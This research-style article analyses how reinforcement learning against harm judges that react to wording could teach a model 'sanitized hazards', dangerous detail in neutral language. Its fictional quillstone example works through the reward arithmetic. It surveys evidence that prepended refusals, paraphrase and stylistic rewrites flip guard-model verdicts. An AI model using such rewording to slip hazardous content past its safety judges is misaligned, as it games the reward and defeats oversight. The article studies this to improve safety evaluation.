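# Sanitized hazard: does training against wording-sensitive harm judges keep dangerous detail in neutral language?

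## What is sanitized hazard, and how does a harm judge train a model?

Developers want language models to decline or answer safely when someone asks for help causing harm. People cannot read every answer a model writes during training, so developers leave much of the reading to a harm judge, a classifier or language model that scores each answer for harmfulness. The score feeds into the training reward, so the model learns to write more answers that the judge rates as less harmful.

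This works only to the extent that the score tracks the actual danger. An answer can sound frightening but contain nothing usable, or read like a manual and contain everything a wrongdoer needs. If the score depends mostly on wording, training may teach the model to drop the alarming words and keep the dangerous details. The result would be a sanitized hazard, an answer that gives hazardous details in neutral language that such a judge scores as safe. This is a prediction based on how the training works, not an established finding.

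### Wording and content

Alarming wording means words, phrases or tone that sound dangerous, whether or not the answer contains anything usable. Hazardous specifics are details that would help someone cause harm, however the answer words them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI safety policy that draws a similar distinction, based on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A general overview of a risky subject can be acceptable under that policy, but step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting for wrongdoing is not.

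This example is invented to keep real hazards out of the discussion. In the country of Oshel, people dig up a grey mineral called quillstone. "Waking" a piece of quillstone makes every bell in town ring until dawn, and the law forbids teaching the method to anyone outside the keepers' guild. To wake the stone, a person must lay it on blue felt, leave it there for a count of forty, and then tap it twice with a wooden spoon. Those three details are the hazardous specifics. The table gives four possible answers to someone who asks how to wake quillstone.

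| | Specifics present | Specifics absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming wording** | *The lurid recipe:* "Here is the forbidden way to unleash quillstone's havoc. Lay the cursed thing on blue felt, count to forty, strike it twice with a wooden spoon, and the town will suffer." | *The scare story:* "Quillstone is a menace. Whoever unleashes it brings havoc on the whole town, and nobody will have peace before dawn." |
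| **Neutral wording** | *The plain recipe:* "Quillstone wakes after a count of forty on blue felt, followed by two taps of a wooden spoon." | *The encyclopedia entry:* "Quillstone is a grey mineral from Oshel. It affects bells, and only members of the keepers' guild may wake it." |

The plain recipe is the sanitized hazard. It contains the same three facts as the lurid recipe, so a troublemaker in Oshel could use either one to wake a stone.

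A surface-cue judge is a harm judge whose score depends more on wording than on hazardous specifics. It separates the table's rows, giving bad scores to the lurid recipe and the scare story and good scores to the plain recipe and the encyclopedia entry. It is therefore wrong about the plain recipe, which is usable, and the scare story, which is harmless. A content-aware judge's score depends mainly on hazardous specifics, so it separates the columns and gives both recipes bad scores. Real judges will fall somewhere in between, because both definitions are matters of degree.

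Instructions can steer a judge towards grading content rather than wording. One item in the grading rubric of *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) fails an answer that teaches specific strategies or operational steps for a forbidden activity, and it exempts safety analysis that gives out no dangerous content. The scare story would pass this item and the plain recipe would fail. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that changes of tone barely affected most of the judges they tested but strongly affected a few.

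Several other kinds of answer are easy to confuse with a sanitized hazard. A vague answer ("people wake it with some cloth and a kitchen utensil") is also neutral, but the reader cannot follow it because it leaves out the felt, the count and the number of taps. An answer that keeps two of these three facts is a partial case, so anyone looking for sanitized hazard has to count specifics as well as sort answers into categories. A refusal contains no specifics. Between refusing and answering in full is the safe-completion, which Yuan and colleagues train for. It gives high-level guidance that nobody could carry out as a procedure. The encyclopedia entry comes close to a safe-completion.

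A full answer with a disclaimer attached is more similar to a sanitized hazard. A lurid recipe is just as dangerous with "For study purposes only" in front of it, and it may also fool a judge. But a disclaimer only adds text to the answer. Zhou and colleagues tested additions of this kind by putting a fixed piece of text before or after an unchanged reply. A sanitized hazard rewords the reply itself, so it has no disclaimer that a developer could remove or discount before judging.

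Neutral wording is not a fault in itself. Chemistry textbooks use it, and the keepers' guild manual presumably does too, since it must contain the plain recipe more or less as it appears in the table. Much of what language models write also sounds like an encyclopedia, so a plain recipe that appears after training proves little, because the model may have written the same thing before. The prediction is that, over the course of training, the alarming words become rarer and the harm score improves, while the specifics remain.

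### The training loop

Training starts with a prompt, such as a question about how to wake quillstone. The policy is the language model being trained, and it assigns some probability to every possible answer to the prompt. Sampling from it several times therefore yields several different answers. The harm judge scores each answer, a formula turns the scores into rewards, and an update adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. This process, called reinforcement learning, then repeats with the next prompt. The policy receives only a number for each answer, with no explanation of why an answer did badly.

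*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), on safety training for models that use software tools, uses a setup small enough to work through by hand. The policy produces four attempts at the same task. A language model compares each of the six possible pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate attempt or declares a tie. An attempt earns 1 for each win and 0.5 for each tie, so its total lies between 0 and 3. A training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then compares each total with the others in the group.

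Suppose the four attempts are the four answers in the table, and the judge is content-aware. The scare story and the encyclopedia entry each beat both recipes and tie with each other, so they get 2.5 points each. The recipes tie with each other and get 0.5 each. The group's average is 1.5, so the two answers without specifics are 1 point above it and the recipes are 1 point below, and the update makes the recipes less likely. With a surface-cue judge, the plain recipe and the scare story swap scores. The plain recipe is now 1 point above the average, so the update makes it more likely. The effect of many such updates depends on what else is rewarded, which the formal argument addresses.

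If all four attempts are plain recipes, every comparison is a tie, every total is 1.5, and no answer scores above or below the average. The update then has no learning signal, even if the judge assesses content perfectly. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes this problem in safety training generally, where the signal fades as a model's answers to a prompt become more alike in safety, and can fade while the unsafe behaviour persists. It would therefore be hard for this method to change a policy that had settled on sanitized hazards unless something brought safer answers into the group.

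### What the reward pays for

The harm score is seldom the whole reward. Many training runs add a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy close to its starting distribution. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the total as

total reward = score − λ × KL divergence from the starting policy

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved since training began, and λ sets the price of moving. A weaker penalty allows more optimization. Theirs was very weak. They set λ to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty came to less than 0.1. On their scale, a gap of 0.1 between two answers means that people should prefer the better one about 52.5% of the time, which is hardly more than a coin toss. They thought the term might be unnecessary. With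 a price that low, little besides the score itself would keep a policy near its old way of writing.

How a model learns to answer harmful prompts depends on whether the reward depends on anything besides harm. A penalty-only reward subtracts for judged harm on these prompts and adds nothing for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues saw something close to this with their harmful prompts, where the training data compared answers only for harm. They thought a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score, and easier to learn than being helpful.

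A joint reward rewards helpfulness and penalizes judged harm on the same prompt. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) combines a penalty for harmful intent, which grows as the harmful text gets longer, with an ordinary reward model's score for helpfulness or fluency. Yuan and colleagues instead multiply each answer's helpfulness score by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A recipe that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets a reward of 0, while an encyclopedia entry that scores 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6. OpenAI used this scheme in training GPT-5. The helpfulness score also credits good alternatives and well-explained refusals, so an answer can be rewarded without any restricted detail. Still, a joint reward can favor the specifics themselves, and the argument for sanitized hazard relies on that.

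If training did move a policy from lurid recipes to plain ones, that would be reward hacking, which means gaining a high training reward in a way that fails the purpose the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy reward that training uses in its place. Reward hacking occurs when optimization shifts probability towards answers that score high on the proxy and do worse on the true objective. In Oshel, the true objective is that the bells stay quiet, and the proxy is the judge's score. Reward hacking doesn't require the model to scheme, since the loop above would raise the probability of the plain recipe whether or not anything in the model represents the judge.

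### Written principles and an AI judge

The best-known way to use a language model as a harm judge is constitutional training, in which the judge applies written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Constitutional AI* at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In the first, supervised stage, a model criticized and rewrote its own harmful answers, and a fresh model was trained on the rewrites. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model received the conversation, both answers and one of sixteen written principles, and chose the answer that fitted the principle better. The researchers combined 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a preference model, a network that gives any answer a score. In the final loop, the preference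 model's score was the reward, so the AI judge did not score the answers of the model being trained directly.

Wang and colleagues point out that the reward signal inherits the blind spots and linguistic biases of the model that supplied the feedback. The principles can add another bias. One of the sixteen is a question about which answer is less harmful, followed by an instruction to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The lurid recipe and the plain recipe are equally harmful, since they teach the same three facts, but the plain one is more polite. A judge that followed this principle exactly would prefer the plain recipe, and it would be right to. Harm should decide between the plain recipe and the encyclopedia entry, provided the judge notices the specifics.

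Bai and colleagues saw wording drift under this kind of reward. Models trained for too long responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or put stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of their answers. One example answer in their paper rejects a racist premise and then reassures the reader at length. It contains no hazardous specifics, so it shows over-optimized wording rather than sanitized hazard.

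In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of separate principles with a new constitution for Claude, a long document that explains its reasons. Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, so a model applying a written text still does some of the judging. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts to the training: documents about the constitution and stories of AIs that behave well, example conversations, and reinforcement learning on a varied set of tasks, some of them aimed at harmlessness. The paper reports that the first two parts improved behaviour greatly but do not replace good reinforcement learning. It lists making sure that rewards agree with the constitution as an open problem.

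## Do harm judges react to wording or to dangerous content?

The argument's first premise is that the judge reacts to wording. If it reacts to dangerous content instead, a policy gains no reward by replacing alarming words with neutral ones, and the argument fails.

The natural test is to keep an answer's specifics, change its wording and see whether the judge's verdict changes. Some researchers add a sentence to an otherwise unchanged answer, which keeps the specifics the same but rewords nothing. Others have a language model rewrite the whole answer in a different style, which is closer to what the prediction describes but may lose some detail.

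Even a large effect of wording would not prove that a judge depends *more* on wording than on specifics. Testing that also requires removing the specifics, keeping the wording, and measuring how much the score changes.

### Adding a sentence to an unchanged answer

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models which of two answers was safer. In one test, the second answer was a copy of the first with an apology in front, so the correct verdict was a tie. They measured how many more comparisons the apologetic copy won than lost, as a percentage of the total. This was 97% for GPT-4 Turbo and between 39% and 83% for eight other models. The apology made almost no difference to Command R Plus (−2%), while the smaller Command R more often chose the version without it (−49%).

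The effect was smaller when the two answers came from different models and really differed. In those comparisons, adding the apology to every answer from one model raised that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, while swapping the order of the two answers moved some win rates by up to 29 points. An apology seems to decide the verdict mainly when the judge sees few other differences between the answers. That may be common in training, because a policy's attempts at the same prompt are often much alike.

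Zhou and colleagues had eight judges label single answers, 300 harmful and 300 refusals. They also measured how often most of the judges gave different verdicts on identical input, which for GPT-4o-mini was 0.5% of answers. Adding a refusal before the unchanged harmful text reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts and 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Llama Guard 4 is a guard model, meaning a harm judge that its developer trained specifically to filter prompts and answers. A different addition, a false statement about the answer's purpose, reversed 12.3% of its verdicts. No addition reversed more than 1.2% of the verdicts of OpenAI's guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is less than its verdicts varied on identical input.

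Both of the damaging additions contain a claim, which arguably changes the content of an answer. Neutral wording adds no claim, so the additions that altered only the tone are a better comparison. These had little effect, reversing on average 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's and at most 0.6% for the other language-model judges. With a disclaimer or a block of imitation reasoning attached, Claude even flagged ten harmful answers that it had originally missed.

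The effect also varied by subject. With the refusal in front, GPT-4o-mini reversed 46% of its verdicts on disinformation and 29% on physical harm, but none of 17 on malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges are most reliable when harmful content looks like code, and least reliable when it is prose that a framing sentence can blend into. If they are right, judges would be less reliable on a recipe for waking quillstone, which is prose.

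Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, looked for the cause of the weakness. They inserted each of three refusal phrases in turn at the start of 282 harmful answers, leaving the original text unchanged. As a control, they inserted three sentences that were not refusals, including a fact about a capital city. The table gives the share of answers for which at least one of the three insertions changed a guard model's verdict from harmful to harmless.

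| Guard model | Training data | Refusal phrases | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

These percentages are out of all 282 answers, including those a guard missed before any phrase was inserted. WildGuard-7B caught only 67.38% at that stage, so the refusal phrases reversed more than half of its detections. Four other guards, whose developers have not disclosed the training data, flipped on 6% to 18% of the answers.

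The training labels are the likely cause. WildGuardMix contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, and none is labeled "harmful". In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals are. A model can therefore get nearly all of these examples right by looking for a refusal and ignoring the rest of the answer. Aegis2 adds 5,200 safe answers that explain risks, offer alternatives or change the subject, so looking for refusals works less well as a way to identify safe answers. The guards differ in more than their training data, so the comparison doesn't prove the cause, but the ordering in the table fits this explanation well.

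The reliance can also be partly removed. Feng and colleagues found that a small set of internal components, at most 8.6% of those in any guard, was responsible for it. Switching them off in seven guards cut the average flip rate from 16.39% to 3.44%, with little change in accuracy on ordinary answers.

A sanitized hazard contains no refusal, so these guards might still catch it. But a judge can learn to rely on alarming wording through the same mechanism, if such wording accompanies the harmful label often enough in its training data.

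### Words that accompany the harmful label

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, counted such words, though in prompts and not in answers. They scored the link between a word *w* and a label *y* as

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log [p(y | w) / p(y)]

where LMI stands for local mutual information. The score is high when a word is common and the label is much likelier in its presence. In WildGuard's training data, the words that stood out for the safe label were question words, because the safe prompts were mostly questions. The harmful prompts were mostly commands, so many of the words that stood out for that label were ordinary ones such as "write" and "create". A judge's surface cue, then, need not be anything a person would find alarming.

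They then built nonsense prompts by randomly drawing from the 100 words most closely associated with the harmful label. These prompts contain no request, so a safeguard should let them pass. WildGuard and another guard model, NemoGuard, rejected more of them as the number of harm-associated words grew. This is a more extreme version of the problem with the scare story, because the prompts had harm-associated words but no content. Words associated with the safe label had the opposite effect, which was much stronger in NemoGuard than in WildGuard.

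The strongest correction to reduce the influence of the harm-associated words raised the share of WildGuard's rejections that were justified from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard caught from 93.6% to 86.3%. The words were useful evidence as well as a source of error, which explains why a judge would learn to rely on them.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more drastic result for linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect malicious prompts. It measures them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Removing the telltale words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, so in most pairs they ranked the harmless prompt above the harmful one. Neither study tested verdicts on answers, which Tasawong and colleagues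 list as future work. A harm judge used in training has to score answers, which usually contain more content than a one-line request.

### Rewriting the whole answer

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tests a change closer to the one the prediction describes. The researchers took 100 answers, half of which a majority of three human annotators had labelled harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one in three styles: as bullet points, in a formal news tone and as a story. New human labels for the rewritten answers agreed with the old ones in at least 99% of cases. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each of four judges missed.

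| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News tone | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Each 0.02 is one of the 50 harmful answers, so the largest rise, 0.24, means the HarmBench classifier missed 18 answers when they were rewritten as stories, up from 6 in their original form. The news tone made it miss six more than the originals, made ShieldGemma miss one more, and made no difference to the other two judges. The effect of style depended heavily on the judge, and storytelling caused more misses than formality.

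The human check can also miss lost details. Nobody in this experiment counted the details, and an annotator can call an answer harmful both before and after it loses one. If a rewritten quillstone recipe left out the number of taps, most people would still say that it taught a forbidden method, but a judge that gave it a lower harm score would be responding to content.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model reword answers to make them longer without changing their meaning. In comparisons between different models' answers, the rewording changed no judge's win rate by more than 2.5 points. When judges compared an answer with its own longer version, several marked the longer one down, GPT-4 Turbo by 25%.

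In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased each answer several ways and checked whether any paraphrase changed a guard model's label. Across six guards, the label changed for fewer than 1% of the answers that a guard had scored as clearly safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those it had scored as clearly unsafe. One guard gave two polite refusals safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41.

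There are reasons to discount the figures for unsafe answers. An answer counted as a flip if even one of several paraphrases got a different label, and a small language model judged whether the paraphrases meant the same thing. The unsafe group may also have contained few answers, since its rates are as round as 50%, 60% and 75%. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about groups of people. Whether such a statement is an insult depends partly on its wording, so a gentler paraphrase may be less harmful, whereas dangerous instructions remain dangerous in gentler words if the details stay the same.

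Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to score all paraphrases of an answer similarly, which reduced the variation by about 58% and slightly improved average accuracy. The benefit carried over unevenly to styles not used in training, a mixture of legalese, Shakespearean English, melodrama and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard 3, flips fell from 58% to 37% among clearly unsafe answers but rose from 6% to 10% among clearly safe ones.

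### Three causes of error

If a judge's verdict shifts by more than chance when only the wording changes, the wording must be responsible. Disagreement between a judge and a person about an answer can have other causes. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight judges on the same answers from two Llama models under attack. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the answers by hand and counted 48 as successful attacks. OpenAI Moderation, a content filter that other researchers have also used as a training reward, matched these labels least well.

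| | Labelled a success | Labelled a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderation flagged it** | 13 | 45 |
| **Moderation let it pass** | 35 | 947 |

The filter and the annotator agreed on 13 + 947 = 960 answers, or 92.3%. That sounds respectable, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 992, or 95.4%. When harmful answers are rare, raw agreement says very little. Wan and colleagues therefore use Cohen's kappa, written κ, which discounts the agreement that would arise by luck:

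κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Moderation flagged 58 answers and the annotator flagged 48. If each had picked that many at random, they would have agreed on about 90.3% of the answers. They actually agreed on 92.3%, so κ is (0.923 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903), or about 0.21. The judge that never flags anything gets 0. GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no verdict had the highest κ, 0.81, with 9 missed successes and 8 false alarms.

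Wording explains most of Moderation's false alarms. Of the 45 false alarms, 34 were answers from Llama-3, and 32 of those contained standard refusal phrases, mostly in reply to requests about bombs or other weapons. The filter receives only the answer, not the request, and it flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs, even though they contained no dangerous detail.

Moderation failed to flag 35 of the 48 successes, mainly because the filter has no category for misinformation. Of those 35, 23 answered requests for misinformation, so their wording doesn't explain why the filter missed them. Neutral wording might explain the other 12, but Wan and colleagues don't say what those had in common.

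Other disagreements come from differing definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o with yes-or-no criteria treated it as parody. Neither verdict is plainly a mistake, since some judges count any answer that does what the request asked, and others count only an answer that could plausibly hurt somebody. The annotator's rule depended on the stakes. An answer about weapons or hacking counted as harmful if it gave steps towards the goal, even if they would not work, but fake news had to be believable enough to do damage. Another annotator might have drawn these lines elsewhere, which would have changed every κ.

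The distinction matters for sanitized hazard because rephrasing raises a policy's reward only when the judge's errors depend on wording. A judge that has no category for some kind of harm gives a lurid recipe and a plain one the same good score, so training against it doesn't push the policy to turn one into the other.

### How far explicit criteria help

In Wan and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o prompts with stated criteria did somewhat better than those without, with a κ of 0.81 versus 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.71 versus 0.65 for ratings on a scale. However, the prompts also differed in other ways.

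Zhou and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running GPT-4o-mini with two sets of instructions. Reversals caused by an opening refusal dropped from 19.9% under the weaker set to 1.7% under a shorter, stricter set, which told the judge to ignore tone and grade only harmful content that someone could act on. The weaker set had also told the judge to grade content and had warned it about refusals followed by operational detail, but this was evidently not enough.

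*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers the missing half of the test, where answers sound harmful but lack the specifics. For each harmful request, it includes four harmful answers and eight harmless ones, some of which are empty affirmations that promise a guide and then stop. A judge gets half credit on a request if it scores all four harmful answers above every refusal, warning or redirection. It gets full credit if it also scores them above the off-topic and empty answers, and three-quarters credit for a tie with the highest-scoring of these.

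Even judges with clear instructions rated the empty affirmations as harmful. One widely used prompt explicitly says that an affirmative opening without harmful content is safe, yet GPT-4o, using that prompt, gave such answers an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. On a request about stealing a neighbour's puppy, it gave the empty promise 1.000 and a real answer in an academic tone 0.667. Each score is an average of three runs, so it rated the empty answer harmful every time and the usable one only twice. This pattern fits a judge that reacts to surface cues, but the puppy request is a single example that the researchers chose to show a failure.

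Yang and colleagues then rewrote the instructions to count content as harmful only if it was unsafe, relevant to the request, and helped achieve it by adding something the request didn't already contain. The overall score of the best prompt-only judge rose from 0.750 to 0.786. A small model fine-tuned on 300 examples with a similar prompt scored 0.896. The best existing method, at 0.823, was a decades-old measure that counts how many words of a known harmful answer reappear in the new one. It doesn't account for meaning, but counting these matches is a crude way of counting specifics. It also requires someone to have a harmful answer already.

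A judge's verdicts also depend on how its criteria are phrased. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge with 12 versions of its instructions, all using the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which version was right. Most of the variation came from copyright requests, where the share judged harmful varied by 39.6 points. The judge was fairly steady on the subjects where hazardous details matter most, varying by 4.3 points on chemical and biological requests and 3.5 on cybercrime.

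Judges are also used on answers unlike those their developers tested them on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit presented at the machine learning conference ICML, compared four specialized judges with 6,642 human labels of answers that models gave under attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Neither changing the threshold for a "harmful" verdict nor averaging the judges' outputs fixed this. The audit reports overall accuracy for three of the judges, and each of these was right in only 17% to 30% of the cases where the other three judges were all wrong.

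To save labour, the researchers sent people only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and people considered about 78% of those harmless. This selection made the task unusually hard because it removed most obvious refusals and left answers that looked harmful to a machine. It also limits what the audit can show about sanitized hazard, since no human saw the answers that sounded safe to the first judge. In addition, the annotators graded how far a model complied, not whether its instructions would work.

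### Neutral wording on its own

No study found so far gave judges the same hazardous details in both alarming and plain technical language, with everything else unchanged. The closest test is by Eiras and colleagues, who rewrote language models' answers in a news tone. The rewrites raised the share of harmful answers missed by 0.12 for one judge and by 0.02 or less for the other three. But the tone of the original answers wasn't controlled. If most were already neutral, the rewrites had little alarming wording to remove, and the experiment would understate the effect of wording.

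Wan and colleagues also tried a ninth judge, a small classifier trained to detect toxic language, but left it out of their comparison. It flagged 3 of the 1,040 answers and none of the 48 successful ones, because most of those gave harmful instructions without toxic wording, even though nobody had sanitized them. A policy trained with this classifier as a reward could satisfy it by avoiding toxic wording while keeping all of the instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b were much steadier when Zhou and colleagues added sentences to harmful answers, but nobody has measured how either would score the same harmful instructions in lurid and plain wording.

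## Why would training keep the specifics and change the wording?

A harm judge that reacts mainly to wording isn't enough to produce sanitized hazards. A policy can also improve its harm score by refusing or by leaving out the details, and either change would make it safer. The prediction that it will keep the details and change the words rests on five premises:

1. The judge weighs wording above hazardous specifics.
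2. On the same prompt, the reward also pays for the specifics, usually as helpfulness.
3. The policy sometimes samples a neutral full answer, meaning one that gives all the specifics in neutral wording.
4. Training reaches that answer before it settles on another answer with a high reward.
5. Nobody corrects the judge in the meantime.

Tests of real judges give the first premise mixed support. What follows from all five together is mostly arithmetic.

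### The reward and the policy that maximizes it

A simple joint reward for one answer is

R = H − λJ

where R is the reward, H is the answer's helpfulness score and J is the harm judge's score. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much reward an answer loses for each point of judged harm. Bai and colleagues used the same letter for the price of the KL penalty, but from here on that price is β (beta).

With the KL penalty included, training tries to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The policy that does this best is

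π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

y is an answer, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting policy, and π*(y) is its probability after ideal training. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. The result is 1 when the reward is 0, larger when the reward is positive, and smaller when it is negative. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The actual probability of each answer is its starting probability times its exponential, divided by Z, the sum of these products over all answers.

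The proof is short. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the formula from an equation that holds for any policy π:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The left side is the training objective to maximize. On the right, β log Z is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. The left side is therefore largest when π equals π*.

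For any two answers a and b, the formula gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

so training multiplies the starting odds between two answers by a factor that depends only on the gap in their rewards. A small β turns a modest gap into a huge factor.

Real training only approximates this. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO, which compares each answer with others in its group, settles on different probabilities. These are still the starting probabilities rescaled by a factor that grows with an answer's advantage over the others, but the factor is not exponential. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation and using the ordinary KL penalty would make it exponential again.

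### Four answers before and after training

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone in Oshel asks how to wake quillstone, and the policy gives one of four answers: the lurid recipe, the plain recipe, the vague answer about cloth and a utensil, or a refusal. The harm weight λ is 2 and the KL weight β is 0.25.

| Answer | Starting share | H | J | R = H − 2J | exp(R/0.25) | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
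| Alarming full (lurid recipe) | 50% | 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.04 | 1.5% |
| Neutral full (plain recipe) | 5% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 11.02 | 40.2% |
| Vague | 15% | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 3.32 | 36.4% |
| Refusal | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 21.9% |

For the plain recipe, 0.05 × 11.02 is 0.551. The four products add up to 1.370, and 0.551 / 1.370 is 40.2%.

Mean judged harm falls by about three-quarters, from 0.47 to 0.11, but the share of answers that contain the specifics falls by only about a quarter, from 55% to 42%. Vague answers have more than doubled, so the policy has become somewhat safer, but by much less than the judge's score suggests.

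The unchanged judge also catches a much smaller share of full answers after training. Suppose it flags every answer that scores above 0.5. Before training, it catches the lurid recipes and misses the plain ones, so it catches 50 of every 55 full answers, or 91%. After training, it catches 1.5 of every 41.7, or less than 4%. A developer who tested the judge only on the starting policy's answers would have had good reason to trust it.

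A weaker KL penalty makes the outcome worse. With β at 0.1 and everything else unchanged, 86% of the plain recipe's answers contain the specifics after training, which is more than before training. Mean judged harm is 0.18, still far below its starting value.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that separates these two outcomes. The training reward must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's answers, and the trained policy must do worse on the true reward than the starting policy did. If the true reward is the absence of specifics, the correlation at the start is about 0.78, because nearly all the full answers are lurid. The share of answers without specifics rises from 45% to 58% with β at 0.25 but falls to 14% with β at 0.1, so only the second case is reward hacking by this definition.

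Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model against a small reward model, using a larger one to stand in for the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. The policy trained without any penalty scored 9.16, and the one trained with a well-chosen KL penalty scored 16.81.

But staying close to the starting policy does not guarantee safety. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proves an upper bound on an evaluator's error that depends on the distance from the starting policy, and shows that distance alone is not enough to rank methods by how vulnerable they are. In the quillstone example, the trained policy with β at 0.25 has a KL divergence of 1.04 from the starting policy. A policy that always refused would never give out the recipe, yet it would be farther away, at 1.20.

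### One update

The formula describes where ideal training ends up, but training gets there through many small updates. Suppose that for one of these the policy samples eight answers: four lurid recipes, one plain recipe, one vague answer and two refusals. The rewards are those in the table above, so their mean is

(4 × (−0.8) + 0.6 + 0.3 + 2 × 0) / 8 = −0.29

The update compares each reward with this mean.

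| Answer | Number sampled | Reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming full | 4 | −0.8 | −0.51 |
| Neutral full | 1 | 0.6 | +0.89 |
| Vague | 1 | 0.3 | +0.59 |
| Refusal | 2 | 0 | +0.29 |

The update makes the lurid recipe less likely and all the other responses more likely. The plain recipe gets the largest increase per sample. Refusals become more likely even though their reward is 0, because the four lurid recipes pull the mean reward below zero. A developer might therefore see refusals and sanitized hazards become more common at the same time.

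Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, uses the plain difference from the mean, while GRPO also divides it by the group's standard deviation (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). The standard deviation here is 0.54, so GRPO would enlarge all the differences by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

If a fifth lurid recipe replaces the plain one, the mean drops to −0.46, and the update reinforces the vague answer by 0.76 and each refusal by 0.46. The group no longer includes a reward for the plain recipe, so the update doesn't directly teach the policy to give it. Pushing down the lurid recipe could still change the odds of a plain one indirectly, because a neural network uses the same weights for many answers.

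### What fails without each premise

If the judge gave both recipes the same score, they would have the same reward, and under the formula the odds between them would stay at the starting ten lurid recipes to one plain one, even if training made both rarer. In the example, the judge rates the plain recipe as less harmful, and this difference multiplies the odds in its favor by about 270, from ten to one against to 27 to one in favor.

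Compared with the vague answer, the plain recipe gains 0.6 for helpfulness and loses 0.3 for its slightly higher judged harm, so including the specifics raises the total reward by 0.3. Without the helpfulness score, a refusal would have the highest reward of the four answers.

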